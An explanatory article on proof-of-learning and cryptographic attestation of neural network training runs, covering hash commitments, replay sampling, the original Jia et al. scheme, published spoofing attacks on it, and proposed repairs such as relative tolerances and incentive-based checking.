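# Proof-of-learning and cryptographic attestation of neural network training runs

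## What does it mean to prove how a model was trained or tested?

Proof-of-learning and cryptographic attestation are methods for giving outsiders evidence about how a neural network was trained or tested. The developer shares material from a training run or test that other people can check. Some versions let them check it without seeing the network or its data.

When a developer reports the training data, computation and test scores of a model it has not released, outsiders mostly have to take its word. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The figures cover 13 models, and OpenAI measured them on a held-out dataset from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration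 in pretraining loss*). The chart also shows an internal model. A reader who has neither the dataset nor the models cannot recompute any of its points.

Pachocki wants figures like these to inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's published reply, describes the idea. Each lab would adopt common limits based on loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A lab that slows down because of a rival's number has good reason to want that number checked, even though it may well be right.

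At present, the closest thing to a check is for a company to invite outsiders in. The evaluation group METR got a close look inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These arrangements help, but the public still has to trust the people the company let in.

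### Three claims in one sentence

Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim about a computation the prover, and the party that checks it the verifier. The developer above is a prover that has to defend claims about how much computation it used, how and on what data it trained the model, and what result it got on the test. These three claims need different checks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying computing workloads, verifying training data, verifying model properties, and proof-of-learning as separate open problems.

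Regulators care how much computation was used to train a model because some laws use that amount to decide which models they cover. The EU AI Act puts requirements on general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people generally overestimate training computation and that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

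Anyone who claims that training used a certain amount of computation must also specify what the total includes. When legislators drafted the EU Act, the first and longest stage of training made up 90 to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of computation to generate synthetic data, for distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and for later training stages, and the rules often leave these out. Even a single run can have two correct totals, depending on whether they include the operations that chips often repeat to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a run that its operator declares as 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.5 × 10^25.

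A developer can show that it did a certain amount of work by producing the work, but to show that it did no more, it has to account for all of its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats checking declared uses of computing power and searching for undeclared ones as separate jobs.

The claim about procedure and data interests the widest range of people. A client who pays someone else to train a model wants to know that the provider followed the agreed recipe, a case that *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists first. Researchers want to know whether a rival method won because it was better or because its developers used data they did not mention. Liu and Sharma (2026) built the system in *Training Witnesses* for these researchers. Governments might ask whether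 the training text contained code for exploiting security holes, or what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early design for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, gives both examples. The procedure includes many details. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the datasets and how the developer sampled from them, the training code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the type of chip, and the run's times and outputs.

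Customers have an obvious reason to want proof of a test result, since a provider can report a better score than its model earned. States could want proof too. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agreement under which developers must test whether a frontier model can help with weapons of mass destruction before deploying the model widely.

A model's test score can be reported accurately even if the model saw the test questions in training, so a verifier who cares about ability needs the data claim as well as the score. Shavit imagines rules that would require all three claims, such as one that forbids training a model past a certain score on certain benchmarks if it has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on code.

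### Training as a chain of updates

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in steps, through a process called gradient descent. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, measures the network's error on them, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. If a weight is 2.0, its gradient is 3 and the step size is 0.1, the next value is 2.0 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7.

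Most training programs also carry some memory of earlier gradients from step to step, the optimiser state. Liu and Sharma therefore write one step as

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = f(θₜ, sₜ, dₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the optimiser state, d for the batch of data and f for the declared update rule. Anyone who holds θ, s and d for step 40,000 can repeat that step without running the 39,999 before it. And the steps add up: if the run began from the declared weights, if every step followed the rule, and if each step began exactly where the previous one ended, then the final weights are what the developer says they are. Developers save checkpoints along the way, copies of the weights at one point in training, and a verifier can use these as places to enter the chain.

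Shavit notes that checking a training run by repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original, and the developer would have to hand over data, weights and settings that it wants to keep secret. The repeated run might also not match the original. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, points out that two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid weights. A verifier who knows only the procedure therefore has no single correct result to compare with. A log of the starting weights and the order of the data removes most of this freedom, but small differences in rounding between machines remain and are a surprisingly large problem.

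### Fixing the record in advance

Spot checks work only if the prover can't rewrite its log after learning which parts the verifier will check. The remedy is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Shavit's design relies on these properties. A chip's firmware records a hash of the weights in memory at random moments, and an inspector can later ask the owner to produce weights that match.

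A prover that publishes such a hash has made a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing it. The prover can later open the commitment by showing the data, which anyone can then hash and compare with the published hash. A bare hash hides only what outsiders cannot guess, because someone who suspects that a file contains only a certain sentence can hash that sentence and check for a match. Careful schemes therefore add a long random string to the data before hashing it.

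With a single hash for the entire dataset, though, the prover would have to reveal all of the data to open any part of it. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. Suppose the dataset has four items, A, B, C and D.

1. The prover hashes each item, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a to b and hashes the pair to get ab, and does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It hashes ab together with cd. The result is the root, and the prover publishes only that.

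To show that C is the third item, the prover supplies C and the hashes d and ab. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was the third item when the root was published. The verifier has seen only one item and two hashes. It would need 20 hashes for about a million items and 30 for about a billion.

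A commitment doesn't prove that the record is true, because a prover can commit to an invented log as easily as to a real one. Digital signatures have the same limit. The scheme in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* binds a developer's signed claims to the exact bytes of a model file, so a user knows that the claims belong to that file and that nobody has swapped it. To establish that the developer used the dataset listed in those claims, someone has to examine the computation.

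### What a good check must do

A good check is complete, meaning it accepts every honest prover, and sound, meaning a false claim passes with only negligible probability. Liu and Sharma prove a version of each property for their system, which replays occasional steps of a run. An honest run always passes. For a run with at least k false steps, they prove an upper limit on the chance of passing, which depends on k and on the amount of checking. This is weaker than the usual standard in cryptography, under which even one false step should make a run fail.

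The prover often also wants to keep some information private. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the private inputs, which cryptographers call the witness. For a test score, the test set, the score and a commitment to the weights might be public, while the weights themselves would be the witness. The verifier would learn that the committed model earns that score on that test, but nothing more about the weights.

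### Four routes, and whom to trust

The field has four main ways of checking the computation itself. In the first, proof-of-learning, the verifier repeats a sample of training steps and accepts the log if the results fall within a tolerance of the recorded ones. The verifier has to trust that nobody can easily forge a log that stays within the tolerance. In the second, the verifier repeats steps exactly and requires identical bits, trusting that both machines round every number the same way. If several providers run the same job and a referee settles their disagreements, the verifier must also trust that at least one provider is honest. In the third, a chip signs a statement of what it ran, and the verifier trusts the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind in which processors attach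 a receipt to each intermediate result, and the receipts add up to the total computation behind a model. In the fourth, the prover produces a mathematical proof that the computation followed the specified rule, and the verifier needs to trust only the cryptography and the program that checks the proof.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare the routes in similar terms and favour proofs, because anyone can check them without trusting a vendor. But one system they cite takes about a thousand times as long to prove a fine-tuning step as to perform it.

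Anyone who relies on a cryptographic proof still has to trust the underlying cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm and withholds the methods, so most readers cannot check the claim. It does exempt the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Some proof systems build their commitments from elliptic curves and others from hashes, and Xia and colleagues describe the hash-based family as plausibly safe against quantum computers. The difference should matter to a verifier who expects to rely on a proof for many years.

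### How much a sample can catch

Both replay routes usually depend on sampling, and the provider must commit to its work before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, it could do the sampled parts honestly and invent the rest. In *OVIG* (2026), a replay protocol for outsourced training, the provider first commits to its whole training trajectory, and a random draw then decides which parts a committee will repeat.

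Suppose a fraction f of the items in a log is false, and the verifier checks k items at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all k of them miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false item is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the steps are false, a verifier who checks 300 steps will catch the prover about 95% of the time, whether the run had a hundred thousand steps or a hundred million. This makes sampling look attractive for huge runs. The calculation assumes that the log is much longer than the sample and that a check always recognises a false step. The second assumption is in doubt because checks have tolerances.

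If only one item in a million is false, the same 300 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding a false one. In a run of a million steps with one false step, the verifier would have to repeat 950,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Shavit's calculations for chip inspections show the same effect. In one example, an owner has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and an inspector wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The inspector would have to sample about 24,300 chips a year for a run the size of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP), but only 771 for a run of about 10^25 FLOP, because the larger run has to occupy far more of the chips.

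Sampling works best against lies that falsify many training steps. If a developer claims a large training run but skipped most of it, most of the reported steps are false, and a sample is likely to include some of them. Sampling is less likely to catch a developer that slipped one undeclared batch of data into an otherwise honest run, because only one step is false.

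## How does proof-of-learning work?

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed checking a training run by repeating a sample of its steps, with some allowance for error. Reuel and colleagues credit them with formalising the idea first. The method had two intended uses, neither of which involved regulators.

One use of proof-of-learning is in disputes over who owns a model. Suppose a thief copies a company's weights and both claim to have trained the model. Both have the final weights, but only the company has the intermediate weights from training. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the verifier is a court or patent office, which could ask both sides for those intermediate weights. The other use is outsourced training, where a model's owner splits the work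 among computers it doesn't control and wants to know that each one did its share correctly. Here the worker is the prover and the owner is the verifier.

For both uses, Jia and colleagues set two requirements on average cost, counting computation and storage:

cost of verifying ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of faking

Proof-of-learning was inspired by proof-of-work, which Bitcoin miners use to show that they have put computing effort into a puzzle. Anyone can check the answer to a Bitcoin puzzle with almost no computation, but the verifier of a training run has to repeat training steps and can save computation only by repeating fewer of them.

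### What the prover records

The log has four parts:

- the weights, saved at regular intervals during training (W);
- the data indices, which identify the examples in each batch (I);
- the data signatures, which are hashes of those examples (H);
- the settings, such as the step size, the network's architecture, the optimiser and the error measure (A, for auxiliary information).

The prover trains the model as it normally would. At every step, it logs the batch's indices, a hash of the batch and the current settings. The weights take up much more space than these, so the prover saves them only every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval.

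When training ends, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs the encrypted file, and publishes the file or its signature with a timestamp, perhaps on a public ledger. The encryption stops a thief from copying the log's contents, and the timestamp stops them from submitting the same encrypted file later and claiming to have been first.

The prover can publish the dataset along with the log or hold it back until the verifier asks for particular batches. If the prover holds the data back, the hashes are essential, because without them a forger could publish invented checkpoints and then look for data to fit them.

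Holding the data back doesn't keep it private from the verifier for long. Jia and colleagues give a formula for the share of the dataset that the verifier can expect to see. For a run of 200 epochs (full passes through the data) with 390 steps each, a verifier that repeats one step per epoch will see about 40% of the examples, and one that repeats 100 steps per epoch will see practically all of them. Jia and colleagues suggest that the two sides could use multi-party computation, which lets people compute something together without showing each other their inputs, but this would add overhead.

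### What the verifier repeats

The verifier then works through the log as follows.

1. It checks the prover's signature and decrypts the log.
2. It tests whether the first set of weights is a plausible starting point.
3. For each epoch, it measures how far the weights moved between each saved checkpoint and the next, and selects the Q largest moves. Q is the verifier's budget.
4. For each selected move, it obtains the data, checks the data against the hashes, loads the checkpoint at the start of the move, and repeats the k training steps.
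5. It measures the distance between its own result and the next checkpoint in the log. If this distance is greater than a tolerance, δ (delta), it rejects the whole log.

In symbols, a repeated stretch passes if d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ, where W′ is the verifier's result and W is the prover's. The distance d is usually Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

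The test in step 2 is meant to catch a thief who trains a stolen model a little further and logs only those steps. Such a log would record real training, but it would start from finished weights instead of random ones. The random weights of a new network normally come from one of a few well-known distributions, so the verifier runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each layer's starting weights. This standard statistical test checks whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a given distribution. If any layer fails, the verifier rejects the log.

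This test is very sensitive. Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 dataset (10 kinds of object) and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (100 kinds). On average, ResNet-20's weights failed the test after seven training steps and ResNet-50's after one. At that point the networks were barely better than random guessing, with accuracies of 10.5% and 1.1%.

In step 3, the verifier checks the largest moves to catch another trick with little work. A thief could train a new network from random weights for a short while, then jump to the stolen model and train that for an epoch. Every step in the log would be genuine except the jump. A verifier that repeated 200 random steps out of 78,000 would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. But honest training moves the weights in small steps, while the jump is about as long as the distance between two unrelated models.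 When Jia and colleagues built logs like this, the jump was far larger than any honest step, so a verifier that repeated the largest step of each epoch would have caught it, also with 200 steps of work. In a blog post on the work, they write that checking the largest one or two steps per epoch was enough against the forgeries they tried (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*).

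A forger who knows the rule can plan for it. Jia and colleagues noted that someone who knows Q could make Q honest steps per epoch with an enormous step size, so that the verifier checks only those. They suggested a larger Q, some extra random checks, or regular tests of the model's accuracy, which such steps would probably ruin. Some later systems choose what to check at random instead. In *SEDULity* (2025), a proof-of-learning design for blockchains, each member of a committee picks its own random stages of the run to repeat. *SciCheck* picks stages using a random value generated only after the prover has committed to its checkpoints, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain.

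### How much error to allow

If computers always repeated a calculation exactly, δ could be zero. In practice, small numerical differences make even honest repeats drift apart (a later section explains where the differences come from). Jia and colleagues write a training step as

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L + zₜ

where η is the step size, ∇L is the gradient and zₜ is a small random error. Each step adds a fresh error, and later steps build on it. They show that the entropy of the process, roughly the amount of information needed to say which path the training took, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible paths therefore grows exponentially.

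The verifier repeats short stretches of training, each starting from a checkpoint in the prover's log, so that errors from earlier steps can't carry over.

To make the errors comparable, Jia and colleagues divided them by a reference distance, the average distance between two models trained separately with the same architecture and data. An error of 1 means that the repeated weights are as far from the originals as a stranger's would be. According to Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, the original experiments created and verified the logs on two different machines. The largest errors, in Euclidean distance, were:

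| What the verifier repeated | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps, each from its own checkpoint | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run from the starting weights | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, using deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Repeating the whole run with the same data in the same order produces a model that is almost as different from the original as an unrelated one. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reports that deterministic operations, a software option meant to remove randomness, nearly halved this difference for the smaller network but did not reduce it for the larger one. They also slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

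The verifier has to set δ above the largest error of an honest run and well below the reference distance. In their blog post, Jia and colleagues set it about two orders of magnitude below the reference distance, or around 0.01 on the table's scale. Honest single steps pass this easily. The right value depends on the hardware, network, data, settings and k, so the verifier has to calibrate it before checking anything. A larger k needs a larger δ because errors build up over longer stretches.

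The verifier has to set δ above the typical honest error, because an honest prover must pass every check. If each honest stretch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, an honest log with 200 checks would fail about 18% of the time. But a larger δ also tolerates larger errors in a forged log. A single δ for the whole run makes sense only if errors behave the same way throughout training, as Jia and colleagues assumed. Several of them later called this assumption an oversimplification in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022).

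### What a check costs

The experiments on CIFAR used 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps in all. The verifier repeats Q stretches of k steps in each epoch, so its work is 200 × Q × k steps. The prover stores 78,000 / k checkpoints. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up roughly 1.1 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. For Q = 1, this gives:

| Checkpoint interval k | Steps repeated | Share of the run | Checkpoints stored | Storage for ResNet-20 |
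|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.3% | 78,000 | 84 GB |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.6% | 7,800 | 8.4 GB |
| 100 | 20,000 | 26% | 780 | 0.84 GB |
| 390 | 78,000 | 100% | 200 | 0.22 GB |

So what the prover saves in storage, the verifier pays for in computation. Many developers already save a checkpoint once per epoch, and Jia and colleagues report that even then the errors stay well below those of repeating the whole run. They take this as good news, since the prover would need no extra storage. But with one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch contains only one stretch, and a verifier that checks the largest stretch of each epoch repeats the entire run. It meets the first cost requirement only in the sense that it costs no more than training. To do much better, the prover has to save far more checkpoints than it otherwise would. (The verifier, as Fang and colleagues point out, is supposed to choose k.)

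Jia and colleagues halved the storage by saving the weights at 16 bits instead of 32, with little extra error. They also considered storing hashes in place of weights, but the verifier's weights always differ slightly, so the hashes would not match. *SciCheck* uses both. At the end of each epoch, the prover commits to its checkpoints with a Merkle tree, then learns which segments the verifier has drawn and deletes the rest. The verifier uses the hashes to confirm that the surviving checkpoints are the original ones, and compares its results with the actual weights, using a tolerance. The prover never has to store more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments already drawn.

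### Models that start from other models

Many developers start with a model that somebody has already trained, rather than with random weights, and train it further. This is called fine-tuning. An honest log of fine-tuning would fail the test on the starting weights for the same reason the thief's log fails it.

Jia and colleagues require a chain of trust. A prover that starts from trained weights has to supply an earlier proof-of-learning for those weights. If that earlier run also began from a trained model, it needs a proof of its own, and so on back to a model that started from random weights. The verifier keeps a record of the proofs it has accepted, so it only has to check a popular base model once. A thief who fine-tunes a stolen model has no proof for the weights it started from, and can't pass them off as randomly initialized weights.

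A chain passes only if every log in it passes, so the chances of passing multiply. If an honest log passes 82% of the time, as in the example above, a chain of three passes about 55% of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how long a chain can be, and they had no real chains to test. A chain also requires the makers of the base model to have kept a log and to be willing to let someone check it.

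### Why faking should cost as much as training

Jia and colleagues assume a well-informed forger. It has the final weights, the architecture, the settings and the full training dataset, which it can modify. It lacks the random parts of the original run: the starting weights, the order of the batches, the random seeds and the hardware's errors. They name four kinds of forgery:

- In retraining-based spoofing, the forger reproduces the owner's log exactly.
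- In stochastic spoofing, it finds a different log that ends at the same weights and contains only valid training steps.
- In structurally correct spoofing, it makes a log with invalid steps that passes the check anyway.
- In distillation-based spoofing, it makes a valid log for a modified copy of the model that performs about as well.

A forger gains from stealing a model only if one of these methods takes less computation than the original training.

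A forger seems very unlikely to reproduce the exact log, because there are exponentially many possible training paths and the forger doesn't know which one the owner took. The forger could instead train a new network with a penalty for being far from the stolen weights. But the log has to state the loss function, and a penalty that contains the final weights before the run has reached them would reveal the forgery.

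The forger could also start at the end and work backwards. In the example from the previous section, a weight of 2.0 with a gradient of 3 and a step size of 0.1 became 1.7. Someone who knows only the 1.7 can write down an equation for the earlier weight:

earlier weight − 0.1 × (gradient at the earlier weight) = 1.7

The gradient depends on the earlier weight, which is the unknown. No known formula solves this equation for a deep network, so the forger has to guess an answer, compute the gradient there, check the error and guess again. Even a perfect first guess needs one gradient computation to confirm it, which takes about as much computation as a training step. Going back 78,000 steps would therefore take at least as much computation as training for 78,000 steps. In experiments with LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the numerical solver needed at least ten times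 as many gradient computations as training did.

A forger might try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. Jia and colleagues tested this by running LeNet-5 backwards for 50 steps, 35 times. With step sizes above 0.0001, the errors grew quickly after a few steps and made the logs invalid. When they ran the two ResNets backwards for 50 steps, the errors were 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps, so both would fail a tolerance of 0.01. The forger also has to arrive at starting weights that look random. When they trained models for 50 steps and then ran them back 50 steps, the recovered starting weights failed the statistical test badly.

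This is decent evidence against working backwards with the solvers Jia and colleagues tried, but it isn't a security proof. They knew of no way to prove the claim formally, so they conjectured that inverting a training run with numerical root-finding methods always takes at least as much computation as training. Even if the conjecture is true, it covers only forgers who solve for the earlier weights in this way. A structurally correct spoof doesn't require solving the equation, since the invented steps only have to land within δ or avoid being selected for checking. Other researchers have since made forgeries that take little computation and pass the check, and Chang and colleagues complain that schemes of this kind still rest on intuition and experiments.

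## How has proof-of-learning been spoofed, and can it be repaired?

The first working spoof appeared in the same year as proof-of-learning. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) exploited Jia and colleagues' assumption that a forger could modify the training data. The forger in this attack has a stolen model and wants a log that ends at the stolen weights but takes little compute to produce.

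The method comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give wrong answers. To make one, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of an image until the network makes the desired mistake. Zhang and colleagues used similar adjustments to control how a training step would change the weights.

### Data that teaches the model almost nothing

They first tried to train a new network for a while and then alter one batch of images so that a single step would jump to the stolen model. This didn't work. Given about as much time as honest training, it left an error of 0.28 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.03 for an honest log. Fang and colleagues couldn't make it work either. They point out that a CIFAR image contains only 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 contains about 270,000, so altering an image gives little control over the update.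 (This can't be the whole explanation, since a batch of 128 images contains about 393,000 numbers.)

In the version that worked, the forger invents checkpoints so close together that each lies within the tolerance δ of the next. The altered images then only have to leave the weights almost unchanged. When the verifier repeats a stretch of training, the weights barely move, so they end up close enough to the next checkpoint to pass. On CIFAR-10, ten rounds of adjustment reduced the squared size of the gradient from about 61 to 0.12, and the altered images looked the same as the originals.

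The test on the starting weights didn't prevent this. It checks whether the values have the right distribution, but not which connection in the network has which value, so an attacker could still choose starting weights closer to the stolen model.

By Zhang and colleagues' count, a fake step takes 31 gradient computations: one for the training step and three for each of the ten rounds. Honest training takes only one per step, but it has 78,000 steps. The spoof is therefore cheaper if it has fewer than 78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps. It can't be too short, though, because the checkpoints would be too far apart to pass. A faster variant adjusts all the batches between two checkpoints together. In the experiments, the spoofs had smaller errors than an honest log and took less time to make within these ranges:

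| Dataset and network | Steps in the honest run | Steps in a successful spoof | Steps in a successful spoof, faster variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

The upper limits come from measured running times, so they don't match the gradient count exactly. Estimates of the computation required also differ. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and estimated that one round of adjustment takes as long as about 14 honest steps. A fake step would then take as long as 144 honest ones, and the slower variant would save computation on CIFAR-10 only below about 540 steps, which is too short to pass. The faster variant would still take less computation than training.

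Zhang and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 into two halves, trained the honest model on one and forged the log with the other, so that a verifier couldn't expose the forger by comparing the datasets. The spoof still passed verification. It also took less time than honest training even when the forger used a Tesla T4, a much weaker chip than the trainer's V100.

The attack's serious weakness is that it needs generous settings. Zhang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and for CIFAR-100 they allowed a tolerance of 0.1, a tenth of the distance between two unrelated models. Fang and colleagues object that the verifier is supposed to choose these settings. When they reduced both the checkpoint interval and the tolerance by a factor of ten on CIFAR-100, the search for suitable images no longer converged. One reason is that training software adds small constants to some calculations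 to keep them stable, so the gradient never quite reaches zero. A verifier could block this spoof by demanding more frequent checkpoints, although the prover would have to store ten times as many.

### Steps too small to mean anything

A forger can get the same effect without altering any images. Zhang and colleagues used a lot of computation to make the gradients small, but a training step multiplies the gradient by the step size, which the prover declares. If the prover declares a step size close to zero, the weights hardly move, whatever the data.

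Fang and colleagues built logs on this principle and called the method the infinitesimal update attack. The forger does no training and fills the log with weights that lie between a random start and the stolen model. Each checkpoint takes about one arithmetic operation per weight, which is less work than running the network once on a single batch. Fang and colleagues put the attack at more than 40 times faster than the earlier one.

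They tested the logs on the same networks and datasets that Jia and colleagues used, with a tolerance of 0.008. The verifier repeated every update in the log, and every update passed. The errors were far below the tolerance on both datasets, and on CIFAR-100 they were less than a tenth of those from Zhang and colleagues' spoof. Unlike that spoof, this attack doesn't depend on how often the prover saves checkpoints.

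One fixed tolerance can't separate honest errors from false steps, because the verifier allows the full tolerance again at every checkpoint. A tolerance of 0.008 is less than 1% of the distance between two unrelated models, but over a log with 780 checkpoints, the permitted errors add up to 780 × 0.008 ≈ 6.2 times that distance, which is enough to get from any model to any other. Honest errors don't add up in this way because they mostly point in unrelated directions, whereas a forger can point all of them at the stolen model. The verifier can't simply lower the tolerance, because honest logs would start to fail.

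### Letting the prover choose what gets checked

To save work, the original verifier repeats only the Q largest updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues had noticed that a forger who knows Q could prepare for this, and Fang and colleagues showed that such an attack works. In their test, with Q set to 5, they forged a log with five genuine updates per epoch, made with a very large step size, and filled the rest of each epoch with smaller, invented ones. The verifier selected the five genuine updates every time.

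If the log has a checkpoint for every step, the forger has to perform only 5 of the 390 steps in an epoch, or 1.3% of the training. A verifier that checked more updates than the forger expected would catch the forgery, so keeping Q secret helps. Choosing updates by size is still a poor rule, because the prover controls the size of its updates and can therefore influence which ones the verifier checks.

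### Comparing the error with the step

Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that shrinks with the update. Let g be the update recorded in the log, and g′ the update that the verifier gets when it repeats the same steps. The stretch passes if

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the update and α is a constant. They used α = 1, so the error has to be smaller than the shorter of the two updates.

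Suppose an honest log records a weight change of 0.05, and the verifier's repeat also moves the weights by 0.05 but ends 0.001 away from the logged result. The log passes under either a fixed or a relative tolerance. Suppose instead that a forged log records a change of 0.005, but the repeat moves the weights by only 0.00001. The gap is about 0.005, so a fixed tolerance of 0.008 would accept the forgery. The relative tolerance would reject it because it allows a gap of only 0.00001, about 500 times smaller than the actual gap.

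The rule also limits the difference in direction. With α = 1, the angle between the two updates must be less than 60 degrees. Fang and colleagues argue that this limit is sensible because training works despite rounding errors, which suggests that the errors seldom change an update's direction much.

In their tests, the new rule rejected both the logs with tiny steps and those made by Zhang and colleagues' method. To check whether the rule would also reject honest training with small steps, they trained a model with a step size 100 times smaller than usual, and the rule accepted all five runs.

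This is a clear improvement and takes almost no extra work. But it still allows an error nearly as large as the update itself, and nobody has shown that a cleverer forger couldn't exploit that. Fang and colleagues prove that there is a smallest tolerance that accepts any given share of honest steps, but they don't know how to calculate it, since the errors depend on the prover's hardware and software. It might even be larger than the largest tolerance that keeps forgers out, in which case no tolerance would both accept that share of honest steps and reject forgeries.

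Zhang and colleagues suggested a different change, making the tolerance larger early in training and smaller later, when honest errors shrink. They acknowledged that a forger could respond by placing its later checkpoints closer together. A verifier could also remove the tolerance by requiring bit-identical results, if two machines can be made to produce them, which a later section covers.

### Random checks and earlier commitments

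Selecting steps at random after the prover has committed to its log, as *SciCheck* does, keeps the prover from influencing which ones are checked. In the log with five genuine updates per epoch, 385 of every 390 steps are false, so a single random check has a 98.7% chance of selecting a false step.

Random checks are much worse at finding one large jump in an otherwise genuine log, which is why Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates. A verifier can, and probably should, do both. But neither helps if the comparison is faulty, as it was for the logs with tiny steps, which passed even when the verifier repeated every step.

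Commitments can also make the data harder to forge. If the prover must commit to every batch before learning which ones the verifier will check, a forger using altered images has to alter them for every batch, not just the checked ones. Fang and colleagues recommend this and see no need for the prover to publish the data as well. The commitment does little against logs with tiny steps, because these work with random data, which takes no effort to produce. It also doesn't show that the model was trained only on the committed data, a problem the next section discusses.

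Timestamps also help against forged logs in ownership disputes. If the real owner has already registered a log, a thief's later log for the same weights comes too late, however convincing it looks. Timestamps are less useful when a developer exaggerates its own training, because there is no earlier log to compare against and the verifier has to judge the developer's log on its own merits.

### Making cheating unprofitable

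In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to make cheating unprofitable instead of trying to catch every cheat. Their setting is a blockchain on which people earn rewards for training models.

The system gives each prover a random seed derived from the previous block and the prover's identity. The seed fixes the order of the data, so the prover can't pick a convenient path or reuse a run prepared earlier. The prover posts a hash of its weights after each stage of training. The verifier then selects stages at random, obtains the weights from before and after each one, and reruns those stages. The results have to match exactly, although Zhao and colleagues concede that a very small tolerance might be necessary because different machines round differently.

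Their experiments assume a reward of twice the cost of training and no fine for cheating. With a trusted verifier that checks ten random stages out of 1,000, the prover's prospects would look like this, in units of the cost of honest training:

| Share of stages trained honestly | Chance of passing | Expected reward | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
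| 99% | 90% | 1.81 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 11% | 0.21 | 0.80 | −0.59 |

A prover that skips 1% of the work saves 0.01 and loses 0.19 in expected reward, so it would do better to be honest. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that the number of checks has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of stages, and that with a moderate fine it doesn't have to grow at all.

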